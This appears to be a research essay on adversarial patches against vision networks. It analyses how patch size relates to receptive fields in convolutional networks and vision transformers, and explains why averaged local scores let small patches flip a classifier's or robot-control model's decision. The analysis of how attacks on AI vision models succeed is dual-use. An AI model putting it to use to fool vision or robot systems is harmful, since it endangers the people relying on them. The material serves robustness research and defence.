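# Adversarial patch size and the receptive fields of vision networks

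## Patches, receptive fields and the question of size

An adversarial patch is a small contiguous region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses freely to make a vision network give a wrong answer. Vision networks are neural networks that take images as input. The simplest kind, a classifier, returns the name of what the image shows. The attack in its present form goes back to *Adversarial Patch* (2017) by Brown, Mané and colleagues, who printed a sticker and laid it on a table next to a banana. The classifier VGG16 labelled photographs of the table "banana" with 97% confidence before the sticker was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards.

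Most earlier attacks added faint noise to the whole image. Every pixel could change, but none by more than a small amount ε, so that a person would notice nothing. A patch attacker makes no attempt to hide and in return may change a few pixels as much as they like. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, write the attack with a mask. Let x be the image, m a grid of the same size that equals 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside it, and δ the attacker's pixel values. The network then receives

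x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the region the image stays exactly as it was, and inside it nothing of the original survives.

A noise attack is limited by ε, and a patch attack by the area of its mask. Attackers need to know how large that area must be for the attack to succeed and what in the network's design determines it. Defenders need to know this just as much, because the strongest guarantees against patches hold only up to a stated size.

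### What the attacker wants

The patch size required depends heavily on the task. Brown and colleagues wanted a universal patch, one that works in any scene. They searched for the pixel values that maximise the average log-probability of one target class over random images, locations, rotations and scales. The resulting sticker works in scenes the attacker has never seen, but it has to be big. Brown and colleagues contrast it with a result of Su and colleagues, who fooled a network on most images by changing only one pixel of each 32×32 image (0.1% of its area). Su and colleagues chose the pixel separately for each image and counted any wrong class as a success.

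A patch of a given size succeeds more often in an untargeted attack, where any wrong class counts, than in a targeted one, where the network must choose the attacker's class. Karmon and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, with patches of 42×42 pixels in images of 299×299, or 2% of the area. They made each patch for one image and one place near a corner. The network chose the attacker's class in 91% of trials, and in 79% it did so with at least 90% confidence. It chose some wrong class in 98%. The pixels in these patches could take values that no displayable image contains, which helps the attacker. When the team kept to displayable values and applied universal patches to 100 unseen images, the network chose the attacker's class in 74.1% of attempts.

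A patch's success can depend on position because its pattern works at only one place or because that place is unusually vulnerable. When Karmon and colleagues shifted a single-image patch by one pixel, the network returned to the original class with high confidence, but this does not show that the original position was special. *TAPDreamer* (2026) reports a test that separates the two effects on FastWAM, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Patches optimised separately for each of four positions all reduced the robot's success rate to 0%. When the upper-left patch was moved unchanged to each of the other three corners, the robot succeeded in 93.5% to 95% of trials, about as often as with a random pattern. The claim that "a patch of this size works anywhere" can therefore mean that each position has some pattern that works there, or that one pattern works at every position, which is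 much harder to achieve.

The attacker may also lack access to the network. An attacker who has the network's weights (the white-box setting) can compute how each pixel affects the output and improve the patch step by step. Without the weights, the attacker builds the patch on other networks and hopes that it transfers. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that a ready-made set of ImageNet patches from earlier work had a success rate of 46.11% on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, but 0.71% and 0.67% on the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny. These figures measure how well existing patches transfer, so they don't establish that transformers are almost immune or show how large a patch built for a transformer would have to be.

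### Minimum patch size and the fooling rate

For a single image, the minimum patch size is the side length of the smallest square in which some choice of pixel values changes the network's decision. It can be defined for a fixed position or over all positions. The minimum over all positions is never larger than the minimum at a fixed position.

Nobody can find the minimum size of a successful patch by testing every possible patch. A 5×5 patch in an ordinary colour image has 75 values with 256 levels each, which makes more than 10^180 possibilities. Experiments therefore give upper bounds on the minimum, set by the sizes at which attacks succeed. A failed attack shows very little, since a better search might have succeeded. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that enlarges the patch until an object detector fails, so every size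 at which it stops is an upper bound.

A lower bound requires a proof, as described in *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The proof must show that the network still returns the correct class for every image that a patch of the given size can produce, wherever the patch sits and whatever it contains. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which such a proof succeeds.

Researchers plot patch size against the fooling rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the attack makes the network misclassify. If the attack found the best patch of each size for every image separately, this curve would never fall, because a larger square can contain the smaller one and copy the original pixels around it. Measured curves sometimes dip, however. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that success against object detectors generally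 rises with the scale of the patch, though not at every step. Such a dip most likely comes from the attack and is not evidence that the larger region is safer, since one fixed pattern cannot copy the surroundings of every image and may suit some scales better than others.

In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) came close to measuring the curve directly. They used small convolutional classifiers for two sets of 28×28 images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothes of Fashion MNIST. At every possible position in each image, they searched for a patch that would make the classifier output a specific class, chosen from its least likely ones.

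| Patch size | Share of image area | Success on MNIST | Success on Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 2.0% | 19% | 27% |
| 5×5 | 3.2% | not given | 50% |
| 6×6 | 4.6% | 45% | 60% |
| 8×8 | 8.2% | 80% | not given |

The attack had to make the network predict an unlikely class, so the success rate for causing any wrong prediction would be at least as high at each patch size. The success rate rises gradually with patch size, which means that the smallest patch that works varies a good deal from image to image. Success also depends on the patch's position. For digits that a 6×6 patch could cause the network to misclassify, McCoyd and colleagues found that the patch worked at an average of 41 out of 529 positions, so a randomly placed patch would have had about a one in thirteen chance of working.

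Other curves are much steeper. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) gives one for OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Attack success stays modest up to 1% of the image area, then reaches 77% at 2% and 99% at 5%. Results vary most between runs at 2% to 3%, where the curve is climbing. For FastWAM, *TAPDreamer* reports that the robot's success rate falls from 65.60% to 3.85% as the patch grows from 3.35% to 3.96% of the image. With random patterns of the same two sizes, the rate falls only from 90.80% to 89.25%. Any study of size needs this control because a larger patch also hides more of the scene.

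Reported sizes are larger again for universal patches. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) optimised patches for 100 target classes on ResNet-50, another convolutional network, and tested them at random places on 512 images. Success dropped sharply once the side of the patch fell below 30% of the side of the image, or 9% of its area. Karmon and colleagues had considerable success with patches covering 2% of the image, but they used a different network and easier conditions, and sizes from different papers are comparable only when the settings match.

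### How a convolutional network reaches a decision

A convolutional network processes the image in layers. Each layer has small grids of weights called kernels, often 3×3. The layer slides each kernel across its input, multiplies the values under the kernel by the weights, and adds up the products. The stride is the number of positions the kernel moves at each step, so a stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height of the output. The output is a feature map, a grid with a vector of numbers at every position, which the next layer takes as input.

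A local feature is the vector at one position of the last feature map. A typical classifier averages all its local features, passes the mean through one linear layer to get a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) point out in *PatchGuard* that scoring each local feature separately and then averaging the scores gives the same class scores. One can therefore think of each position as contributing its own evidence for each class. The step that combines these contributions, here a plain average, is called aggregation.

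A pixel can influence a local feature only if a chain of kernels connects the two. The set of all such pixels is the theoretical receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its size by counting backwards from the output. Write r(l) for the width, measured on the feature map of layer l, of the region that feeds one position of the last map. At the last layer r = 1, and each step back gives

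r(l−1) = s(l) · r(l) + (k(l) − s(l)),

where k(l) is the width of the kernel in layer l and s(l) its stride. Take three layers with 3×3 kernels and stride 1. One position of the last map draws on 1 + 2 = 3 positions of the map before it, those draw on 3 + 2 = 5 positions of the first map, and those on 5 + 2 = 7 pixels. The theoretical receptive field is 7×7. If the first layer has stride 2 instead, the last step gives 2 · 5 + 1 = 11, so a single early stride widens the field considerably.

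Theoretical receptive fields become very large in deep networks. Xiang and colleagues give 483×483 pixels for ResNet-50, whose usual input is 224×224. A square 483 pixels wide covers the whole of such an image wherever in the image it is centred, so in theory every pixel can affect every local feature of ResNet-50. The theoretical receptive field alone therefore gives no reason for a patch to have any particular size.

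### How a vision transformer reaches a decision

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) dropped convolution and adapted the transformer, a design from language processing. Its vision transformer cuts the image into squares, usually of 16×16 pixels. The paper calls these squares patches, which has caused some confusion with adversarial patches. A 224×224 image gives 196 squares, in 14 rows of 14. A linear map turns the pixels of each square into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the square's position. The network also puts a class token in front, which doesn't come from any part of the image.

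The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the base model. In each layer, an attention step updates every token with a weighted sum of vectors computed from all the tokens. The attention weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the network computes them from the tokens for each image. Several of these calculations, called heads, run in parallel. A small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the classifier computes its class scores from the class token. Attention therefore also aggregates information from across the image, since the class token gets all its information about the image through the attention weights.

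From the first layer on, an adversarial patch spreads differently through a vision transformer than through a convolutional network. A 16×16 patch (0.5% of the area of a 224×224 image) that lines up with the transformer's grid changes exactly one of the 196 image tokens. After a single attention step, it can influence every other token, including those at the opposite edge. In a convolutional network with 3×3 kernels and stride 1, the same patch's influence spreads by one position in each direction per layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe this as a difference in built-in assumptions, because convolution treats the image as a set of neighbourhoods in every layer, whereas self-attention is global.

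### The claim

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that the influence of pixels across a theoretical receptive field follows a Gaussian curve. They also showed that the pixels with more than a negligible effect, called the effective receptive field, fill only a fraction of the theoretical one. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, infer from this that a patch's effect on the last feature map must stay concentrated around the patch, so most local features hardly change.

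This suggests that in convolutional networks, the effective receptive field sets the patch size an attacker needs. If a small patch can alter only the few local features near it, the attacker has to enlarge it until it alters enough of them to shift the average. It also suggests that global attention removes this limit, because a token under the patch can contribute to the update of any other token, however far away. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) makes a similar argument about segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. It finds that models with wider effective receptive fields are more vulnerable to patches and attributes this mainly to attention. Comparing finished models cannot establish that explanation by itself, because they tend to differ in many ways besides the width of their receptive fields.

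Experiments could contradict either half. If the first is right, shrinking the effective receptive field of a convolutional network should raise its minimum patch size. Attacks on two networks with equally wide fields should also need patches of about the same size, even if one network averages its local features and the other combines them by voting. If the second is right, a transformer should be vulnerable to smaller patches than a comparable convolutional network when the attacker has the same knowledge and goal, and restricting the transformer's attention to short distances should make larger patches necessary again.

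## How influence is spread inside a convolutional receptive field

Pixels inside a theoretical receptive field differ greatly in how many paths connect them to the local feature. In the earlier example, three layers of 3×3 kernels give a 7×7 field. Along a single row, three positions have one path each after one layer. After two layers, five positions have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths, and after three layers the seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In the full square, the row and column counts multiply, so the centre pixel has 49 paths to the feature and each corner pixel has one. Luo and colleagues based their theory of the effective receptive field on this imbalance.

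### Influence as a gradient

The partial derivative ∂y/∂x measures the influence of a pixel x on a unit y. It is the change in y per unit change in x, for very small changes in x. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, gives this value for all pixels at once. Setting the gradient to 1 at the central unit of the output map and 0 at every other unit, then propagating it back to the image, produces one number per pixel. The effective receptive field is the region where these numbers are not negligible.

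In a network that only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results, the derivatives are the same for every image. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which make the derivatives depend on the image. Most results about effective receptive fields are therefore averages over many images.

### Why the profile is roughly Gaussian

The simplest case has n layers of k×k kernels with stride 1, one channel, equal weights and no nonlinear steps. Backpropagating through each layer convolves the gradient with the kernel once more. A square kernel with equal weights splits into a horizontal and a vertical part, so studying one dimension is enough.

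If the k weights in a row each equal 1/k, they behave like probabilities. The gradient at a pixel then equals the probability that a random walk ends there. The walk starts at the output unit and, at each layer, moves to one of the k positions under the kernel with equal chance. Its final distance from the centre is the sum of n independent steps. One such step has variance (k² − 1)/12, and the variances of independent steps add up, so the standard deviation of the profile is

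σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12).

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent steps is approximately Gaussian. Multiplying the horizontal and vertical profiles gives a round, bell-shaped distribution of influence over the image.

The width of the theoretical field, n(k − 1) + 1, grows linearly with the number of layers n, while σ grows only with the square root of n.

| Layers of 3×3 kernels | Theoretical width | σ | σ as a share of the width |
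|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 pixels | 3.7 pixels | 8.9% |
| 80 | 161 pixels | 7.3 pixels | 4.5% |

Quadrupling the number of layers makes the theoretical field about four times as wide but only doubles σ, so the effective field's share of that width halves. Pixels near the edge of the theoretical field contribute almost nothing. Along one row of the 20-layer network's field, the centre pixel has about 377 million paths to the unit, while the pixel at either end has one.

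Unequal kernel weights change the width of the influence profile more than its shape. They make some steps of the random walk more likely than others, which changes the variance of each step. Luo and colleagues found that influence spreads furthest when all the weight is in the four corners of the kernel. For 20 layers of 3×3 kernels, this raises σ from 3.7 pixels with equal weights to 4.5 pixels, and the profile is still close to a Gaussian.

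Networks start training with random weights whose mean is zero. The gradient at each pixel therefore averages zero, but its variance spreads from layer to layer by the same rule as before and forms the same bell curve. The typical size of the gradient is the square root of this variance, so its profile is √2 times as wide, with a σ of 5.2 pixels for the 20-layer network.

### What the derivation assumes

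The derivation requires every layer to have the same kernel or, with random weights, the same weight variance up to a constant factor. It also assumes that the gradients are independent of the weights. The random walk requires positive weights because probabilities cannot be negative. Luo and colleagues left fixed kernels with mixed signs to later work, though they found that the conclusions held reasonably well for them in practice.

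The central limit theorem gives convergence in distribution, so the total influence inside a sizeable region approaches the Gaussian value, though the influence of a single pixel may differ from it. The approximation is therefore suitable for estimating how much influence falls under a patch near the centre, but it can be far off at the edge. At the end of the 41-pixel row, the Gaussian value is more than 100 times the exact one.

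Most convolutional networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, after each convolution. Its derivative is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so it blocks some paths and leaves others unchanged. If inputs are equally likely to be positive or negative, and independent of the weights and gradients, the ReLU scales the whole profile by a constant and keeps its shape. Luo and colleagues tested 20-layer networks with random weights and found that the profile was close to a Gaussian when averaged over 100 runs with different weights and inputs. As depth increased, the field's size rose with a slope of 0.56 on logarithmic axes, where the theory predicts 0.5, and its share of the theoretical field fell with a slope of −0.43, where the theory predicts −0.5.

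### Stride, dilation and skip connections

A stride of 2 doubles the length in pixels of every step of the walk in later layers. If the first of the 20 layers has stride 2, σ rises from 3.7 to 7.2 pixels and the theoretical field from 41 to 79. Both nearly double, so the effective field's share of the theoretical width hardly changes.

Strides have an even stronger effect when they are repeated. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, analysed networks with equal weights and a stride equal to the kernel width F. The effective field in these networks has width F^n after n layers, so it grows exponentially with depth. With stride 1, they recovered the square-root rule. A measurement on a trained network also indicates that strides account for much of the field's growth. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for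 Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) computed the effective fields of ResNet-50 on 5,000 COCO photographs and found that the field grows from one stage to the next by roughly the stride between them.

Dilation leaves gaps between the weights of a kernel, so the same number of weights spans a larger area. Luo and colleagues replaced three ordinary layers of a 15-layer network with either stride-2 or dilated layers. Both changes widened the effective receptive field considerably.

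Skip connections instead keep influence closer to the centre of the receptive field. They add a layer's input directly to its output, so a path can pass through the layer without moving sideways. Many paths therefore take fewer sideways steps than the network has layers. ResNets, including ResNet-50, have skip connections throughout.

Strides and gaps also make the profile uneven from one pixel to the next. When a kernel three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel in a row lies under two kernel positions and its neighbours under only one. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, found the resulting checkerboard in ResNets and related networks, even in the gradient of the final output. It disappeared after they padded the kernels to an even width and trained the networks further. *Dilated convolution with learnable spacings*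 (2021) shows similar grid patterns in a network with dilated kernels. A smooth Gaussian therefore describes influence fairly well over a region many pixels wide, but not at individual pixels.

### Effective fields of trained networks

Luo and colleagues tracked the effective receptive fields of two ResNets through training. The first network classified 32×32 CIFAR-10 images with 89% accuracy and used no strides or pooling. Its theoretical field was 74×74 pixels, larger than the image, yet its effective field did not fill the image even after training. The second network labelled the pixels of street scenes. It halved the resolution four times and had a theoretical field of 505×505 pixels. Its effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and about 150 afterwards, or 3% and 7% of the theoretical area.

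Training thus widened both fields, so the architecture alone does not determine them. Kim and colleagues give further evidence from networks trained on ImageNet. They computed the gradients of the central position of the last 7×7 feature map with respect to the pixels of 224×224 images. They set negative gradients to zero, averaged the rest over a collection of bird photographs and fitted a Gaussian to the result.

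| Network | Theoretical width | Fitted σ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 pixels | 75 pixels |
| ResNet-34 | 899 pixels | 97 pixels |
| ResNet-50 | 427 pixels | 64 pixels |
| ResNet-101 | 971 pixels | 60 pixels |
| ResNet-152 | 1451 pixels | 60 pixels |

The theoretical width for ResNet-50 differs from the 483 pixels that Xiang and colleagues give because implementations of the network differ in detail. Each σ here is the average of the horizontal and vertical fits. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, the theoretical field more than triples while σ stays at about 60 pixels, so the added depth does not widen the effective field. This contradicts the square-root rule for trained networks. Skip connections are a plausible explanation, since a very deep ResNet may rely mostly on short paths. When Kim and colleagues trained the networks further on a different image collection and measured them on it,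 σ for ResNet-34 fell from 97 to 80 pixels, although its theoretical field had not changed.

These figures suggest that a small patch can reach more than a few local features. Although the effective field of ResNet-50 is a modest part of its theoretical field, two standard deviations on either side of the centre span about 250 pixels, more than the width of a 224×224 image. The same profile approximately describes how one pixel's influence spreads across the last feature map. Positions on that map are 32 pixels apart, so a σ of 64 pixels equals two positions on a map only seven positions wide. A feature two positions away from a pixel still receives about 60% as much influence from it as the nearest feature does.

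### Larger kernels

The formula for σ shows why designers who want wide effective fields prefer larger kernels to more layers. One layer of 31×31 kernels with equal weights gives a σ of 8.9 pixels, and a network of 3×3 kernels would need 120 layers to match it. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, built RepLKNet on this principle. To limit the computation and the number of weights, each large kernel processes only one channel, and 1×1 kernels mix the channels. With kernels of up to 31×31, the network needs 18.6% more computation and 10.4% more weights than a version with 3×3 kernels in their place.

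Trained large kernels spread influence less evenly than equal weights would. Ding and colleagues examined 13×13 kernels in another network, MobileNet V2, and found that the weights were largest at the centre and generally smaller further out. For a trained kernel, 8.9 pixels is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

One way to compare networks is to find the smallest central rectangle that contains a given share of all pixel contributions, then measure how much of the image area it covers. One set of measurements used 50 ImageNet pictures enlarged to 1024×1024 pixels. *FFNet* (2024) reports the same type of measure for ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with 7×7 kernels.

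| Network | Largest main kernel | Area holding 20% of contributions | Area holding 50% | Area holding 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3×3 | 0.9% | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 3×3 | 1.1% | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7×7 | 2.2% | 7.9% | 64.6% |
| RepLKNet-13 | 13×13 | 11.2% | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| RepLKNet-31 | 31×31 | 16.3% | 43.2% | 98.6% |

A perfectly even spread would give 20%, 50% and 99%, and RepLKNet-31 comes close. Half of its contributions lie in a central square 673 pixels wide, compared with 183 pixels for ResNet-101. The two RepLKNets are especially useful to compare because they have the same number of layers and channels and differ only in kernel size.

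Before computing the percentages, Ding and colleagues discard negative gradients, sum the rest over the images and colour channels, add one, and take the logarithm. The logarithm compresses large contributions more than small ones, which makes a concentrated field look flatter. How much flatter depends on the overall size of the gradients, which can differ between networks, so the ranking in the table is more reliable than the exact ratios.

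Later designs used even larger kernels. In *WBMM*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace the growth from ConvNeXt's 7×7 kernels through RepLKNet to SLaK's 51×51 and PeLK's 101×101, though another successor, UniRepLKNet, uses 13×13. Large kernels run slowly on ordinary hardware. Song and colleagues measured a slowdown of 71–78% when single-channel kernels grow from 5×5 to 13×13, and of 92–94% at 27×27. Their alternative divides the feature map into windows and lets every position in a window draw on all the others. A 14×14 window covers 7.8 times the area of a 5×5 kernel and still runs faster than that kernel.

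Beyond a certain size, larger kernels also stop improving accuracy. In *PeLK* (2024), kernels of up to 51×51 and 101×101 both reach 81.6% on 224×224 ImageNet pictures, and kernels of up to 151×151 reach 81.2%. Training for accuracy therefore does not generally push a network to use the full width of its kernels. *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026) observed this directly in networks that trace blood vessels, where the effective field largely stopped growing once larger kernels no longer improved the result, although the theoretical field kept growing. Connecting every position to every other does not guarantee a wide effective field either. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) tested models that predict a function from a few known points. One of them, SConvCNP, can in principle use points at any distance, but its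 effective field stayed local after training.

Large kernels can change the shape of the field as well as its width, and a single σ describes the field poorly when it isn't Gaussian. In *UniConvNet*, Wang and Xi (2025) compared several networks on 1,000 images at 224×224 pixels. ResNet-101 had a narrow field that faded gradually from the centre. SLaK and UniRepLKNet had much wider, non-Gaussian fields, with strong influence at unexpected places or similar influence at quite different distances. By combining 7×7, 9×9 and 11×11 kernels, Wang and Xi obtained a wide field that still fades smoothly. They compare the fields as images and give no widths. *Convolutional Networks with Oriented 1D Kernels* (2023) reports that long, thin kernels widen ConvNeXt's field but favour the horizontal and vertical directions.

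### How much of the field a patch covers

Where the Gaussian does fit, it gives the share of a local feature's influence that lies under a patch. For a square patch with side a, centred on the field, the share is

p = [erf(a / (2√2 σ))]²,

where erf is the error function and the expression in square brackets is the share of a one-dimensional Gaussian within a/2 of its centre. The square appears because the patch has to cover the profile in both directions.

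| Side of the patch | Share of influence covered |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 15% |
| 2σ | 47% |
| 3σ | 75% |
| 4σ | 91% |

In the network with 20 layers of equal 3×3 kernels, a side of 4σ is about 15 pixels. A 15×15 patch covers 13% of the area of the 41×41 theoretical field but accounts for more than 90% of the influence. Position matters as much as size. If a patch with a side of 2σ moves 2σ sideways from the center, its share of the influence drops from 47% to 11%.

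The same calculation for ResNet-50 gives very different proportions. With a σ of 64 pixels, a patch would have to be 128 pixels on a side (33% of the area of a 224×224 image) to cover 47% of the influence on a single local feature. A 32×32 patch (2% of the area) covers about 4%, even for the feature directly above it. Yet Karmon and colleagues fooled Inception v3 in nearly every trial with patches of 2% of the image. Inception v3's effective field may be narrower than ResNet-50's. Unless it is much narrower, though, those patches covered only a small part of the effective field of every local feature, so an attacker evidently doesn't have to fill the field.

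### Why the effective field gives no security guarantee

A small share of the influence can be enough because a patch attacker may change pixels by large amounts. This is true even for a linear unit, whose derivative predicts the effect of a change of any size. Let G be the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels, and let pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise that changes every pixel by at most ε can shift the unit's output by up to εG. A patch that covers a share p of G can change mid-grey pixels by 0.5 in either direction, so it can shift the output by up to 0.5pG. The two attacks are equally strong when p = 2ε. At ε = 0.03, a typical strength for noise attacks, the patch needs only 6% of the influence to match the noise, and a centred square with a side of 0.62σ covers that much.

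The attacker also chooses the changes so that their effects add up. Suppose 1,024 pixels have gradients of equal size, as they roughly might under a 32×32 patch near the centre. Random changes to these pixels partly cancel, so their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of pixels, to about 32 times the effect of changing one. Changes that match the signs of the gradients have 1,024 times that effect. Tomasini and colleagues found that sensitivity to random noise grows in proportion to the size of the effective field, because ReLUs remove the negative part of the noise and the rest accumulates. But they studied typical disturbances, so their result doesn't limit how large the effect of deliberately chosen changes can be.

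In a network with nonlinear steps, the derivative can also miss a pixel's influence. For example, a unit might output max(0, b − 0.8), where b is the mean brightness of a small region. If b stays below 0.8 in all the test images, the derivative is always zero and the region does not appear in the unit's effective field. But a white patch over the region raises b to 1 and the output to 0.2. Gradient-based attacks might have trouble finding this change, but a proof of robustness has to account for it.

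Averaging also hides differences between images and between channels. Kim and colleagues note that the gradient for a single image is sparse and varies from image to image, and that the smooth profile appears only after averaging over many images. An attacker who makes a patch for one image can exploit whichever paths through the network are active for that image. The usual measurements also combine all the channels of a local feature, whereas an attacker needs to change only the combination of channels that favours a particular class. A pixel with a small average effect can have a large effect on that combination.

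Only the theoretical receptive field has a hard boundary. Pixels inside it but outside the effective field have weak influence on ordinary images, but measurements of the effective field don't rule out a strong effect from a patch placed there. ResNet-50's theoretical field covers the whole image, so this uncertainty applies everywhere outside its effective field.

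## How a small patch changes a convolutional network's decision

A patch can fool a convolutional network even though it covers only a small part of every local feature's effective receptive field. Its effect on the class score depends on how many local features it reaches and how much it changes each one, because the network averages over these features.

### How many features the patch reaches

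Let the theoretical receptive fields of the local features be r pixels wide and start every s pixels. A patch with side p touches a field whenever the field starts within a stretch of p + r − 1 pixels. In each direction, the patch therefore reaches at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features, where the brackets mean rounding up. Xiang and colleagues derive this formula in *PatchGuard*.

ResNet-50 has a receptive field width r of 483 pixels and a stride s of 32. A patch of 39×39 pixels (3% of a 224×224 image) could reach 17 features along each axis, but the last feature map is only 7×7, so the patch reaches all 49 features wherever it is placed. If the receptive fields were 65 pixels wide, the same patch would reach at most four features along each axis, or 16 of the 49.

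### How far each feature moves

A patch may lie within a feature's receptive field and still hardly change the feature, because, as Xiang and colleagues note, influence falls off steeply away from the centre of the field. They call this concentration exponential. The gap between centre and edge does grow exponentially with network depth, but influence doesn't fall off exponentially across the field at a fixed depth. They base their argument on counting paths in a small example, not on measurements of a trained network.

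A wider effective field spreads a patch's effect over more of the feature map. Kim and colleagues fitted a Gaussian with a σ of 64 pixels to the effective field of ResNet-50. With a field of that width, a small patch in the middle of the image influences the features one, two and three positions to the side about 88%, 61% and 32% as much as the middle feature, and those in the corners of the map about 11% as much. With a σ of 16 pixels, the first neighbour would receive 14% as much influence as the middle feature, and the second almost none.

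These proportions come from gradients, which can be a poor guide once a patch is in place. Karmon and colleagues took images that a network misclassified because of a patch and used gradients to find which pixels to change to restore the correct class. Much of the gradient lay outside the patch, and for some images hardly any lay inside it.

The pixels around the patch also matter, because every feature that depends on the patch depends on its surroundings too. When Karmon and colleagues moved a patch made for one image to another image, it worked only if they also moved a border of the original image about a quarter as wide as the patch on each side.

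### How averaging adds up the changes

Let z(i, c) be the score for class c at position i of the last feature map, and N the number of positions. The score of the whole image for class c is the average

S(c) = (1/N) · Σᵢ z(i, c).

The network prefers a wrong class t to the right class y when

Σᵢ [z(i, t) − z(i, y)] > 0.

The decision depends only on the sum of the scores across positions, so an attacker can change it by altering many positions a little or a few positions a lot. Suppose all 49 positions of ResNet-50's last feature map favour the right class by 5 points and the patch changes k of them. The changed positions must then favour the wrong class by more than 5 · (49 − k)/k points on average.

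| Positions changed | Lead the wrong class needs at each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 240 points |
| 4 | 56 points |
| 9 | 22 points |
| 16 | 10 points |
| 25 | 5 points |

One extreme value can outweigh 48 ordinary ones because an average doesn't limit how much one value can contribute. If each position had one vote, the attacker would have to win 25 of the 49 positions, however high the scores were.

In practice, the range of pixel values limits the scores that a patch can produce. When Karmon and colleagues applied universal patches to unseen images, patches with unrestricted values changed Inception v3's original prediction every time, but patches with displayable values changed it in only 78.9% of attempts.

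The same sum shows what the width of the effective field contributes. Suppose each local score has a total sensitivity G, meaning the sum of its absolute gradients over all pixels, and that this sensitivity follows a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A pixel at distance d from the centre of a feature's field then has an influence of

G / (2πσ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

on that feature. With features every s pixels, adding this up over all of them gives about G/s², provided that σ isn't much smaller than s and the pixel isn't near the edge of the image. Dividing by N gives the pixel's influence on the average:

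G / (N · s²).

The result does not depend on the field's width σ. For ResNet-50, N · s² is 49 · 32² = 50,176, which is exactly the number of pixels in a 224×224 image. A patch that covers a share a of the image therefore has about the same share of the total influence on the average. As with a single linear unit, the patch can shift the average by up to 0.5 · a · G if the pixels it covers are mid-grey.

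This undermines the first half of the claim, at least for networks that average their features. A patch does not have to cover a unit's effective receptive field to change the decision, because the decision depends on a sum over many units rather than any single one. When the field is wider, the patch changes more features, but it changes each one less.

In this calculation, the width of the receptive field can still matter indirectly. Networks with wider fields may also have a larger G, so smaller patches would suffice. But a pixel may raise the score at some positions and lower it at others, and these effects are more likely to cancel when fields are wide. With wide fields, pixels near the edges also have less influence, because some of the features that would have drawn on them lie beyond the map. With a σ of 64 pixels, a pixel under a corner feature influences the average only about 42%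 as much as one in the middle. Karmon and colleagues nonetheless succeeded with patches near the corners.

### The ResNet-50 case study

Xiang and colleagues looked at the local scores and final decisions of ResNet-50 under attack. They used 5,000 random validation images from ImageNet and the validation images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The patch covered 3% of the pixels. For each image, they chose five random places, optimised a patch at each for 500 steps to cause any wrong answer, and kept the best result.

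| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local predictions without a patch | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Wrong local predictions with a patch | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Wrong decisions with a patch | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

A local prediction is the class with the highest score at one position. On ImageNet, most local predictions are wrong even without a patch, since many positions depend largely on background. A pretrained ResNet-50 still classifies about three quarters of ImageNet images correctly, because scores at the positions with correct local predictions can outweigh the rest in the average. A patch can change the decision in the same way, by producing scores for the wrong class that are high enough to outweigh those at other positions.

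On ImageNet, patches raise the share of wrong local predictions by 24.5 percentage points, or about 12 of the 49 positions, yet almost every decision by the network is wrong. On ImageNette, more than two fifths of the positions still give the right class. Xiang and colleagues found that the patches tend to produce extremely large scores for the wrong class at some positions, and these scores dominate the average.

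The 24.5 points probably understate how many positions the patch changes. A position that was wrong before and moves to the attacker's class counts as wrong both times, so it doesn't add to the difference. The percentages therefore can't separate the effects of many altered positions and a few extreme scores. Separating them would require repeating the decisions with the local scores capped. The 99.9% also includes images that the network would have misclassified without a patch.

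Xiang and colleagues attribute the changed local predictions mainly to ResNet-50's large theoretical receptive field, which is 483×483 pixels. A patch needs a large field to affect distant positions, but the case study tests only one architecture, so it can't show how the result would change with a smaller field.

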